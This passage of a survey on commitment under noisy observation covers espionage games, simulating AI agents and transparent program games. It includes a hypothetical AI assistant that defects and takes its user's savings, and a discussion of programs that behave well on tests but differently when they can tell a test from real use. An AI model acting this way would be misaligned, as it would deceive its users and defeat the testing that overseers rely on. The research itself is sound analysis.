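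Leaders' private reasons for their choices are one source of doubt. Suppose that 15 per cent of leaders always choose C for such reasons, and the follower cannot tell which leaders these are. If all the others choose S, signal C is right about 61 per cent of the time, so the follower answers it with C. An ordinary leader then earns 4.8 by choosing S and 4.2 by choosing C, so she chooses S and neither player has to randomise.

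Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studied this kind of uncertainty more generally. In his model, the leader knows something that directly affects her own payoff but not the follower's. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain, when the error is small, every equilibrium outcome is close to the outcome with perfect observation, except that leaders within some range may all choose the same action. In the simpler example with two kinds of leader, both kinds choosing C is also an equilibrium.

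Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that when observation is noisy, the leader benefits from moving first only if the signal is valuable to the follower. This is slightly too strong, because it is enough that the follower loses nothing by reacting to the signal. In the mixed equilibrium with a 10 per cent error, the follower's average payoff is 2.1, and it would be the same if he ignored the signal and always answered S.

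Kim's *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* challenges the assumption of certainty with the example of a worker whose output matches his effort 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise falls one unit short. If his employer sees output one unit below the effort she expected, the standard theory requires her to believe that he still made that effort. Kim thinks it more reasonable to suspect him, and proposes that players need not trust an expected strategy if it would very rarely produce the signal they received. Under this proposal, Bagwell's example has an equilibrium in which the leader keeps the advantage, as well as the one in which both players choose C. But the employer's suspicion doesn't require a new theory, because she would be right to suspect the worker if even slightly more than one worker in 10,000 shirked by one unit.

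### When looking costs something

A similar problem arises if the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, but only by paying an inspection cost k. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy 2004) shows that the leader's advantage again disappears in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the cost. A follower who is certain of the leader's choice has no reason to pay to see it, and a leader who knows that the follower won't look has no reason to choose S.

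If k is small, there is also a mixed equilibrium that preserves the leader's full advantage. With k = 0.1 in the example, she chooses S 90 per cent of the time. The follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. Looking gains him 1 when she has chosen C and nothing when she has chosen S, so his average gain from looking is 0.1, which equals k. The leader earns 5 if she chooses S. If she chooses C, she is equally likely to get 4 or 6, which also averages 5.

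This remedy is not always available. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that in many standard market games, a small observation cost leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower could see nothing. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that these games often have no mixed equilibrium when players can choose any amount from a continuous range. But Morgan and Vardy found that the leader's advantage returns if players sometimes make mistakes, as in McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, because the mistakes give the follower a reason to look.

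### What people do

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1998. They assigned 120 economics students to three versions of the game, in which the signal was wrong 0, 1 or 10 per cent of the time. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Another 22 people played ten rounds with a 10 per cent error rate. The payoffs were in Deutschmarks, but the incentives matched those in the example, so the equilibrium probabilities were the same.

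In the noisy versions, each leader wrote her choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the signal would be correct. The experimenters wrote the signal on the outside of the envelope and sealed it. The follower opened the envelope only after responding, and so learned each time whether the signal had been correct.

| Signal error | Rounds | Leaders choosing S in first round | Leaders choosing S in last round | Leaders choosing S in all rounds |
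|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

When the error was large enough to notice, inexperienced leaders behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted, but most moved to S as they gained experience. In the last three rounds of the longer session, the same two leaders made all the C choices. They told the experimenters that C felt less risky because S could bring the lowest payoff. Leaders with no error chose S less often than those with a 1 per cent error, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom.

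The followers' behaviour explains why leaders learned to choose S. In Bagwell's equilibrium, followers always answer C, but after signal S they did so only about 8 per cent of the time. Huck and Müller suggest that experienced players may have reached van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, because the leaders' choices in the last rounds are statistically compatible with it. The followers' choices fit it less well. Over all the noisy rounds, followers answered S after signal C only about 14 per cent of the time, while the equilibrium requires 37.5 or 49 per cent.

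Followers had good reason to believe the signal, because their uncertainty about the leaders' choices was well above the error rate. Leaders chose C in 17 per cent of games with a 1 per cent error. With a 10 per cent error, they chose it in 49 per cent of games in the short session and 29 per cent in the long one. This fits Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's explanation better than it fits an exact mixed equilibrium. But the experiment lasted at most ten rounds, and followers might rely less on the signal if nearly all leaders settled on S.

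*The quality of the signal matters*, Müller's paper on a later experiment, reports that these results depend on the quality of the signal, not on players knowing who physically moves first. Morgan and Várdy's 2004 experiment had a comparable result for observation costs. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept their advantage only when observing their move was cheap.

### Reacting to the signal itself

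Bagwell's problem does not arise if the follower is bound to match whatever signal he receives, as in the models of codes of conduct. With a 10 per cent error, the leader earns 4.8 by choosing S and 4.2 by choosing C, so she chooses S. If the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, she chooses S whenever d − f is at least 1/2, so a small false-alarm rate only slightly raises the detection rate required.

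Being bound in this way makes the follower worse off. He knows that the leader has chosen S, but he still answers C after every false alarm, so he averages 1.9 instead of the 2 he would get by always answering S. If the leader knew that he ignored signals, both would choose C and the follower would get 4.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, where b is 3 and c is 1, both players can benefit if the follower is bound to a rule. A follower who maximizes his own payoff will defect after any signal, however accurate. A leader who cooperated would therefore get −1, so both players defect. Suppose instead that the follower is bound to cooperate when the signal indicates that the leader cooperated, and to defect otherwise. If the signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the leader expects 1.7 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting. She therefore cooperates, and the follower averages 2.1 instead of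 the 0 he would get without the rule.

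## Paying to learn an opponent's strategy

In Vardy's game, the follower could pay to see a move that the leader had already made. A player might also pay to find out what someone is planning, as a firm does when it bribes a rival's employee. *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) adds this option to ordinary two-player games. Player 2 settles on an action. Player 1 may buy a device that sends her a noisy signal about it, choosing among devices that differ in price and accuracy. She then picks her own action, and both players receive the payoffs of the original game, with the price of any device deducted from hers.

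Capraro and Halpern say that similar concerns motivated their own model, but translucent players learn about each other for free, and any of them may be visible. In a game with espionage, only player 1 can spy, and she has to pay for it.

### A trust game with inspection

Suppose player 1 can walk away from a deal or trust player 2, who can then cooperate or defect. She can also pay an inspection cost k to learn for certain what he has decided, and trust him only if he will cooperate. He cannot tell whether she has inspected. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

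| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Trust** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Inspect** | 1 − k, 1 | −k, 0 |

Without inspection, player 2 would defect if she trusted him, so she walks away and both get 0.

As in Vardy's game, player 1 will pay to look only if she is in doubt. Player 2 therefore has to randomise, because if he always cooperated, she would trust him without looking, and he would then do better by defecting.

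Let x be the probability that player 2 defects. If x is below 1/2, player 1 would trust him without inspecting, so inspection is worth x to her because it saves her from losing 1 when he defects. If x is above 1/2, she would walk away without inspecting, so inspection is worth 1 − x because it lets her gain 1 by staying when he cooperates. Inspection is therefore never worth more than 1/2 to her.

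For any k below 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 defects with probability k. Player 1 inspects half the time and otherwise trusts him blindly. Her expected payoff is (1 − k) − k = 1 − 2k whether she inspects or trusts blindly. He gets 1 by cooperating. If he defects, he gets 2 when she hasn't inspected and 0 when she has, which also averages 1. With k = 0.1, he defects a tenth of the time, she gets 0.8 and he gets 1. Both are better off than they would be without inspection.

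The equilibrium without trust also remains. If player 1 expects player 2 to defect, she walks away without inspecting, and he has no chance to show that he would have cooperated.

### Which outcomes spying makes possible

Solan and Yariv characterise every pattern of outcomes that could arise in equilibrium for some set of devices and prices. Player 1 must choose the best action given what she learns from her signal about player 2. Every action player 2 sometimes takes must give him the same expected payoff, taking into account how his action affects player 1's signal, and no other action can give him a higher one.

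In the trust game with k = 0.1, player 2 cooperates and player 1 trusts him 90 per cent of the time. He defects against a trusting partner 5 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 5 per cent he chooses to defect but she finds out and does not trust him. Their actions are correlated even though they choose separately. Solan and Yariv call such patterns semi-correlated, after correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, whereas here only player 1 receives a message.

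In games where each player has two actions, they find that the price of information determines whether player 1 buys it but, except in special cases, not which information she buys. When she buys a signal, she acts as if it were certainly right, although she knows it may be wrong, because a signal she would disregard isn't worth paying for.

As *Theoretical Models of Industrial Espionage* (Barrachina Monfort, 2012) summarises, equilibria of the original game in which nobody randomises remain, since a spy has nothing to learn, but cheap espionage may change the set of mixed equilibria. Spying sometimes makes both players better off, though the outcome need not be efficient.

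Spying can also leave the spy worse off. In the chain-store model, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent either accommodates it or starts a price war. Suppose the firm gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2 if the firm stays out, both get 1 if the incumbent accommodates, and the firm gets −1 and the incumbent gets 0 in a price war. Without espionage, the incumbent will accommodate the firm if it enters, so the firm enters and both get 1. Solan and Yariv (1998) found in *Games with Espionage*, an earlier version of their paper, that when espionage is cheap enough, some incumbents accommodate and others fight.

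The arithmetic is the same as in the trust game. Incumbents fight with probability k, and the entrant inspects half the time and otherwise enters blindly. An incumbent who plans to fight gets 2 if the entrant finds out and stays away, and 0 if the entrant enters blindly, which averages 1. Some incumbents are willing to fight because the entrant might find out. Incumbents do as well as before, but the entrant's payoff falls from 1 to 1 − 2k.

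Solan and Yariv show that espionage occurs in such a model exactly when the incumbent's being able to commit openly would change the payoffs. It would here, because an incumbent that could commit to a price war in advance would keep the entrant out and get a payoff of 2.

### Small leaks in repeated games

When the same players meet many times, even a very unlikely leak of one player's strategy can have a large effect. *Information leakage forces cooperation* (Matsui 1989) studies a repeated game in which one player has a small chance of learning the other's strategy and revising his own in response. Barrachina Monfort reports that if only one player can spy and revising barely lowers his payoff, every subgame perfect equilibrium is efficient, however small the probability of a leak. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies would remain best responses at every later stage,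 and efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, with b = 3 and c = 1, permanent mutual defection is not an equilibrium. Suppose both players expect to defect in every round. The player whose strategy may leak could switch to one that defects until the other player cooperates, and then cooperates for as long as he does. If her new strategy stays secret, he keeps defecting and she loses nothing. If it leaks, he learns that he can give up 1 in one round to gain 2 in every later round, so he revises his strategy. Switching therefore raises her expected payoff.

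Folk theorems, by contrast, also allow mutual defection as an equilibrium. An efficient agreement can still be unfair, such as one that gives one player 0.5 and the other 2.5. When both players can spy, Matsui's result holds only if the probability of a leak is small enough.

### Spying on a firm that wants to deter entry

*Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano, 2014) studies an incumbent that can expand its capacity to discourage a potential rival. The rival enters only if it thinks the incumbent probably has not expanded. It cannot see whether the incumbent has expanded, but it has an intelligence system whose report is correct with a given probability. The payoffs below, with the incumbent's first, fit the assumptions in Barrachina Monfort's version of the model.

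| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent expands** | 1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Incumbent does not expand** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |

Suppose both firms know how accurate the system is. If it is right half the time, its reports are worthless, and the rival expects a payoff of 0 while the incumbent expects 1.33. As the accuracy rises to 60 per cent, the rival's expected payoff rises to 0.2. Above 60 per cent, that payoff drops back to 0.

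This is because the incumbent responds to being watched. If the rival always believed an 80 per cent accurate system, the incumbent would do best to expand every time, and the rival would learn nothing from the reports. In equilibrium, the incumbent expands 80 per cent of the time. A report that it has not expanded is then as likely to be wrong as right, and the rival expects to gain nothing by entering. The incumbent's payoff rises with the system's accuracy, from 1.6 at 60 per cent to 2 when the system is perfect. Barrachina Monfort concludes that the incumbent should be willing to subsidise the rival's spying.

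This result depends on both firms knowing the system's accuracy. Tauman and Barrachina, in *Industrial Espionage with a Noisy Intelligence*, find the opposite when only the spying firm knows it. The incumbent then responds to the accuracy it expects, so the spying firm can improve its system without causing the incumbent to expand more often.

Barrachina Monfort also lets the rival choose how accurate a system to build. If the incumbent sees this choice, the rival never chooses an accuracy above the threshold, which is 60 per cent in the example. The rival builds no system, however cheap, if the incumbent loses less by expanding unnecessarily than by being unprepared when a rival enters. In the example, the incumbent loses 2 by expanding unnecessarily and 1 by being unprepared, so the rival may still want a system.

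Spying on a firm's costs has a different effect, since the firm cannot change its costs in response to being watched. *Limit pricing* means charging a low price to make potential rivals think that one's costs are low. *Entry with two correlated signals* adds a spy to a standard model of limit pricing and finds that a moderately accurate spying system can lead to profitable entry. According to Barrachina Monfort, a rival without a spy would stay out of the market whenever firms with high and low costs charged the same price.

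A spy who acts on information may reveal that she has it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who listens to a target over several periods. If she acts boldly on what she hears, the target discovers that she is spying. If she does nothing, the target becomes less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, which makes acting boldly more attractive next time.

### Simulating an artificial agent

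A player whose opponent is a computer program may be able to learn what it will do by running a copy. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds this option to an ordinary game by giving one player an extra action, "simulate". A player who chooses it pays k, learns what the other is about to do and makes the best response. The simulation is always accurate, and the simulated agent either does not know about it or cannot react to it.

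In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, it takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in total. Bobble shares some of the source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant in a sandbox. In the equilibrium with simulation, Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the assistant without simulating it. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both would gain nothing if she walked away.

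Alice simulates more often than player 1 in the earlier trust game because Bobble has more to gain by defecting. She simulates just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so her simulation rate does not depend on what a simulation costs her. If the cost fell to $3,500, she would still simulate with probability 5/6, but Bobble would defect half as often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in simulation games generally, a change in the cost of simulation affects only the simulated player's behaviour, unless the change crosses one of a finite number of costs at which the type of equilibrium changes.

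Kovařík and colleagues also show that player 1 always simulates if k is negative, meaning that she is paid to do so. Player 2 is then in the position of a leader who makes a fully visible commitment. If k is high enough, player 1 never simulates and the original game is unchanged. At intermediate values of k, an equilibrium of the original game survives if k is at least as large as the value of the information player 1 would gain by simulating. In the trust game, for example, player 1 can still walk away in equilibrium if player 2 cooperates with probability at most k. If he cooperated more often, she would want to simulate.

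### Who gains from simulation

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in what they call generalised trust games, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary Nash equilibrium if player 2 could openly commit to an action. The theorem also requires that when player 1 has several equally good responses to an action, player 2 is indifferent among them. Under these conditions, player 1's inability to trust player 2 is the only obstacle to a better outcome.

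The theorem does not guarantee that the players will reach this equilibrium. In the trust game, it is also an equilibrium for player 1 to walk away and player 2 to defect with certainty, at any non-negative cost of inspection. Inspection can help only if player 1 expects player 2 to cooperate fairly often.

In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulator. For example, if player 1 can simulate player 2 and wins by guessing the number player 2 has chosen, player 2 would prefer simulation to be as expensive as possible.

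The simulated player can also gain at the simulator's expense. In the following game from Kovařík and colleagues, player 1 chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 always chooses Left because it gives him a higher payoff whatever player 1 does. She responds with Down and gets 2, while he gets 1. If she can simulate him, he can gain by choosing Right, because when she predicts this she responds with Up and he gets 2. If simulation has a small cost k, there is an equilibrium in which he chooses Left with probability k/2 and Right otherwise, while she simulates half the time and otherwise chooses Up. She gets just under 1, about half of what she gets without simulation. As with the entrant who could spy, she does worse because player 2 knows she has this ability and changes his behaviour.

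Simulation harms both players when cooperation depends on privacy. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who consider starting a company together. If they do, player 2 puts his share of the profit in a password-protected account. Player 1 could try to guess the password and steal the money, but a wrong guess would send her to prison, so without simulation she leaves the account alone and each gets 100. If she could cheaply simulate his choice, she would steal the money. He would expect this and refuse to start the company, so neither would get the 100.

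They also construct a game in which both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost. The deal would be unfair to player 1 if she never simulated and unfair to player 2 if she always did. Since either player can decline to take part, the cost must be one at which player 1 simulates only some of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard to determine whether simulation in an arbitrary game introduces an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the original ones. The problem is much easier when simulation is cheap and the payoffs contain no ties or other numerical coincidences. Each player then randomises between at most two actions, and a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

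These results assume that player 1 simulates the same agent she will deal with. But the other party might give her fake source code or change the program afterwards, and companies may refuse to share code that contains trade secrets. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable. Inaccurate simulations raise further problems, which a later section covers.

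### Why one-sided inspection fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the trust game, player 1 wants a partner who will cooperate, so she only needs to know whether player 2 will. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, she will defect whatever she learns about him, so the information is worth nothing to her and she won't pay for it.

Even an open commitment to cooperate would give player 2 only −1, so free inspection would not help either, and the theorem on generalised trust games does not apply.

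The threshold α ≥ c/b does not conflict with this, because it assumes that the player who might detect a defection would otherwise cooperate. If player 1 could commit to cooperating unless she inspected player 2 and found him defecting, she would need to inspect only a third of the time, because defecting would then get him no more than the 2 he would get by cooperating. She would get 2 − k/3.

### Coin tosses and simulation in both directions

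Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation predicts an agent's exact action even if the agent randomises. This is reasonable for a program that generates its random numbers with a formula the simulator can also run. But if the program uses a physical source of randomness that nobody can predict, a simulation would reveal only the probability of each action. Kovařík and colleagues left this case for later work, and it completely changes the result for the trust game.

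Player 1 is willing to trust player 2 if he cooperates with probability at least 1/2. He has no reason to cooperate more often than that, because doing so would lower his payoff without making her any more willing to trust him. But if he cooperates only half the time, she expects 0 from trusting him and would lose k by simulating him first, so she never simulates. Since he would defect if she trusted him without simulating, she walks away. No equilibrium with trust remains for any k greater than 0.

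Inspection becomes useful again if player 1 can choose how much to trust player 2. Suppose there is also a larger deal, which gives each player 4 if player 2 cooperates but gives her −16 and him 8 if he defects. She will choose it over the smaller deal only if he cooperates with probability at least 5/6. At that probability she expects to gain 2/3, which can cover the cost of inspection, k. If k is below 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which he usually cooperates with probability 5/6, but with probability k adopts a plan of always defecting. She inspects about 15 per cent of the time and otherwise accepts the smaller deal. Her expected payoff is 2/3 − 5k/3 and his is about 1.7.

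In the Prisoner's Dilemma, visibility must run in both directions, and each player needs a reason to respond to what they see. The same three researchers later proposed recursive joint simulation, in which two agents watch a simulation of themselves in the same situation before they act. The simulated agents may first watch a simulation too, and so on. Each level has a probability δ of a further simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Each pair sees the results of all the simulations below it, and no agent can tell whether it is in a simulation or the real game.

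This is strategically equivalent to a repeated game. An agent that has seen three earlier results is in the same position as a player in the fourth round, and δ corresponds to the probability that the game continues. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent programmed to defect at the start would get 3 only if the other agent had no simulation to watch, which has probability 1 − δ. Otherwise the other agent would see the defection and defect in return. Defecting therefore yields 3(1 − δ) on average, and cooperating is at least as good if δ is 1/3 or more. This is the same threshold as for α, because δ is the probability that the other agent sees the defection in time.

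In program games, programs can also simulate each other directly, as in a 2019 paper by Oesterheld that Kovařík and colleagues cite. One such program cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. If two copies meet, each may simulate the other, which may lead to further simulations, but eventually one simulated copy cooperates without simulating anything. Every program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate.

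A program that always defects gets 3ε against this program, while a copy of this program gets 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium in the running game as long as ε is at most 2/3. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since extended the approach to more players and a wider range of agreements. They prove a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of random numbers. Without a shared source, such programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

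## Programs that see only part of each other

A player who wants to simulate another program needs a working copy of it, but players often have much less information. A company may know only that a rival built its software from the same code, or it may be able to question the rival's system without seeing how it works. Researchers have adapted program games to such cases by giving each program either a single number that measures how different the two programs are or a belief about which program it faces.

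### Cooperating with similar policies

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each player submits a policy to act for them. Each policy receives a number that measures how much the two policies differ, then chooses an action. The number might come from a mediator who inspects both policies and wants the players to cooperate.

Oesterheld and colleagues studied such a simple signal for a practical reason. If two neural networks read each other in full, at least one must take in a network at least as large as itself. Most successful networks are far larger than their inputs, and Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks under full transparency.

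The main example is the running game with 1 added to every payoff. This section keeps the original payoffs, since adding 1 does not affect the players' incentives. Each player chooses a threshold, and the player's policy cooperates if its reading of the difference between the two policies is at most that threshold. The actual difference is the gap between the two thresholds. Each policy's reading is this gap plus its own random error, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, if the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4. The first policy then cooperates when its error is at most 1/4, which happens 25 per cent of the time, and the second when its error is at most 1/2, which happens 50 per cent of the time.

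If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both policies always cooperate. This is an equilibrium. If one player lowers her threshold by a small amount δ, the gap becomes δ. The other policy cooperates if δ plus its error is at most 1, which has probability 1 − δ. Her own policy cooperates if δ plus its error is at most 1 − δ, which has probability 1 − 2δ. She therefore saves 2δ in costs but loses 3δ in benefits. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, she earns 1.9 instead of 2. Once she has lowered her threshold by 1/2, she never cooperates, so she has saved the full cost of 1 but lost at least 1.5 in benefits. Raising her threshold would not help, because it would only make the other policy cooperate less.

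For any b and c, she saves 2δc and loses δb, so both policies can cooperate in equilibrium if b is at least 2c. The other policy's cooperation falls by half as much as hers, as if it detected half of her defections, so this is the earlier condition α ≥ c/b with α = 1/2.

The shape of the random error's distribution matters, but its size does not, because players can scale their thresholds to match it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if b is 2, c is 1 and the errors follow a bell curve, the players' thresholds in equilibrium are equal and no higher than the peak of the curve, so each player cooperates at most half the time. In the running game, where b is 3, both players can cooperate about 95 per cent of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution.

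Mutual defection is also an equilibrium in the example, since two policies with thresholds of 0 never cooperate. The players are also in equilibrium if they share any threshold between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1/2, each player cooperates half the time and earns 1, and neither gains by changing their threshold alone.

### Which agreements a measure of difference supports

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. For any pair of strategies that gives each player at least their minimax payoff, some measure of difference makes the pair an equilibrium. It is enough for the measure to return 0 if both players submit the policies they agreed on and 1 otherwise. The agreed policies carry out the agreement when they receive 0 and punish the other player when they receive 1.

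Players can therefore reach the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's programs without reading any code themselves. But the measure must identify the exact policies in the agreement, which may require someone else to read them in full.

Some of these measures also have little to do with similarity. In the running game, the players could agree that one always cooperates and the other cooperates two-thirds of the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 2.33. The measure that supports this agreement treats these two different policies as identical and two copies of the first policy as different.

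More natural measures lead to equal payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for symmetric games in which, as in the running game, each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does. The measure must treat the players symmetrically, and no policy may look more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does. A player must also be able to look as different as possible while acting in almost any way, so that a large difference reveals nothing about how they will act. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for one of them and at least as good for the other.

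For example, suppose the first player cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, so they earn 0.9 and 2.1 respectively. The first player could instead submit a copy of the second player's policy. If that policy cooperates at least as much with similar policies as with different ones, both copies cooperate at least 60 per cent of the time, and the first player earns at least 1.2. The unequal arrangement is therefore not an equilibrium.

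Full transparency did not determine whether the players would cooperate or how they would divide the gains. This theorem determines the division if the players reach one of the best equilibria, but they could still both defect.

### Training networks to recognise similar networks

To test whether neural networks can learn such policies, Oesterheld and colleagues designed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated task. Each network's action is a mathematical function, which counts as cooperation to the extent that it is close to one target function and as defection to the extent that it is close to another. Full cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. In the payoffs below, each player gets 0 from mutual defection and 4 from full mutual cooperation.

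The two networks took turns learning to do better against each other's current version. Networks that began with random settings generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −0.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating only with similar policies is the best response to a policy that does the same, but a random network is very unlikely to be such a policy, and the best response to almost any other network is to defect.

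The researchers therefore began another 28 runs with a separate stage of training, in which each network learned to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. In every run, the networks learned to cooperate when the perceived difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. The networks then trained against each other as before, and in 26 of the 28 runs they settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about 2.2, or just over half the possible gain, although results varied widely between runs. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs.

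The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then somewhat less as they trained against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues note that learning to distinguish copies from random networks may not prepare a policy for an opponent that has learned to defect. Such an opponent may look much more like a copy than a random network does, so a policy may keep cooperating with opponents that are too different from it.

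### Reading a program without predicting it

A program that can read all of its opponent's code may still be unable to predict what the opponent will do, because working it out takes too long. Critch and colleagues' DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a set length. Their CUPOD has the same kind of limit but cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. A CUPOD limited to ten characters therefore cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. If the limit is a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

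If the limit is large enough, two CUPODs defect against each other, because Löb's theorem applies to their defection just as it does to the cooperation of two DUPOCs. This happens even though CUPOD might seem more cooperative than DUPOC, because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Such results are hard to guess. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95 per cent wrongly predicted defection.

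DUPOC cooperates with a wide range of programs, but only if it can prove within its limit that they will cooperate. DUPOC may defect against a program that would have cooperated but has very tangled code, so the limit gives designers a reason to make their programs easy to understand.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues have since answered this for a proof system of their own design. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and in their system, making the same exchange in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the running game, DUPOC earns 3 and CUPOD loses 1.

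Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in the earlier paper. The earlier paper described a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and claimed that this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates. With a large enough limit, it defects against every program. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the statement is true if the program defects. A proof of the statement would make the program defect and therefore make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues used a computer to check their results.

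### Deviations that the other player cannot detect

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that cannot read each other's code. The players choose from a known list of programs. A transparency map specifies, for each program, what belief its opponent receives about it. This belief assigns a probability to every program on the list. A map that assigns the same belief to every program reveals nothing, while one that always assigns probability 1 to the correct program reveals everything. Duclaux and colleagues treat the map as something a designer might choose by controlling what programs can learn about each other.

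In the similarity game, a policy might receive a different number each time it meets the same opponent. A transparency map has no such random error. It may give an incomplete or misleading view of a program, but it always maps the same program to the same belief.

A map can reveal a lot about programs without making cooperation possible. For example, it might reveal a program's author and language, but this would not deter defection if every author had written both cooperative and uncooperative programs in that language. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she submits and any belief it receives, she could replace it with one that takes any action she wants in response to that belief, without changing the belief the other player's program receives.

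They prove that when both players have undetectable deviations, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomisation are those of the original game. Suppose both players cooperate in an equilibrium of the running game. One player can replace her program with one that defects but produces the same belief. The other program can't react to the change, so it still cooperates, and her payoff rises from 2 to 3. The original programs were therefore not in equilibrium. The same argument shows that in an equilibrium of any game, each player must be choosing a best response to the other's action. All the original equilibria without randomisation also remain, because the players can submit programs that take those actions regardless of what they learn.

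In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is impossible in any equilibrium without randomisation if even one player can deviate undetected. That player must defect, so the other has no reason to cooperate.

Undetectable deviations exist only if every group of programs that look the same contains at least one program for each possible action, so they cannot exist if every program produces a different belief. In the similarity game, every change of threshold also changes the gap between the policies, so a player cannot deviate without affecting the signal. But a player who could make her policy cooperate less without changing the measured difference would gain by doing so.

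Testing a program without seeing its code can leave it an opportunity to defect. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program may behave well on every test input and differently on all others. Testing therefore deters defection only if the program cannot tell a test from the real interaction.

### How much transparency is enough

The theorem does not settle whether players can cooperate when they can hide some deviations but not others. Duclaux and colleagues investigated this with eight programs that play the running game. One always cooperates, one always defects, and two are DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four decide by simulating how the opponent would treat certain other programs. One of these does whatever the opponent would do against the program that always cooperates.

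Each program receives a belief about which opponent it faces and adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were. It cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. For example, a program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80 per cent probability that it has met such an opponent. A version of DUPOC that works this way can be exploited, because the belief it receives when facing a defector may give most of the probability to cooperative programs.

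Duclaux and colleagues built their transparency maps to give more probability to programs that resemble the actual opponent. They measured resemblance in behaviour by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and resemblance in code by counting the changes needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

The transparency level is the share of a player's uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average, assuming that the eight programs are equally likely before the signal. At a level of 0.48, the player's remaining uncertainty is on average about the same as with three equally likely programs. At 0.14, it is about the same as with six. The table shows the lowest level at which both players can cooperate with certainty in equilibrium.

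| Caution level | Transparency needed, comparing behaviour | Transparency needed, comparing code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency. A program's belief about a suitable partner must reach its caution level, and its belief about a defector must stay below that level. With no transparency, the two beliefs are the same. They move apart as transparency increases, and the belief about a suitable partner must move further to reach a higher caution level.

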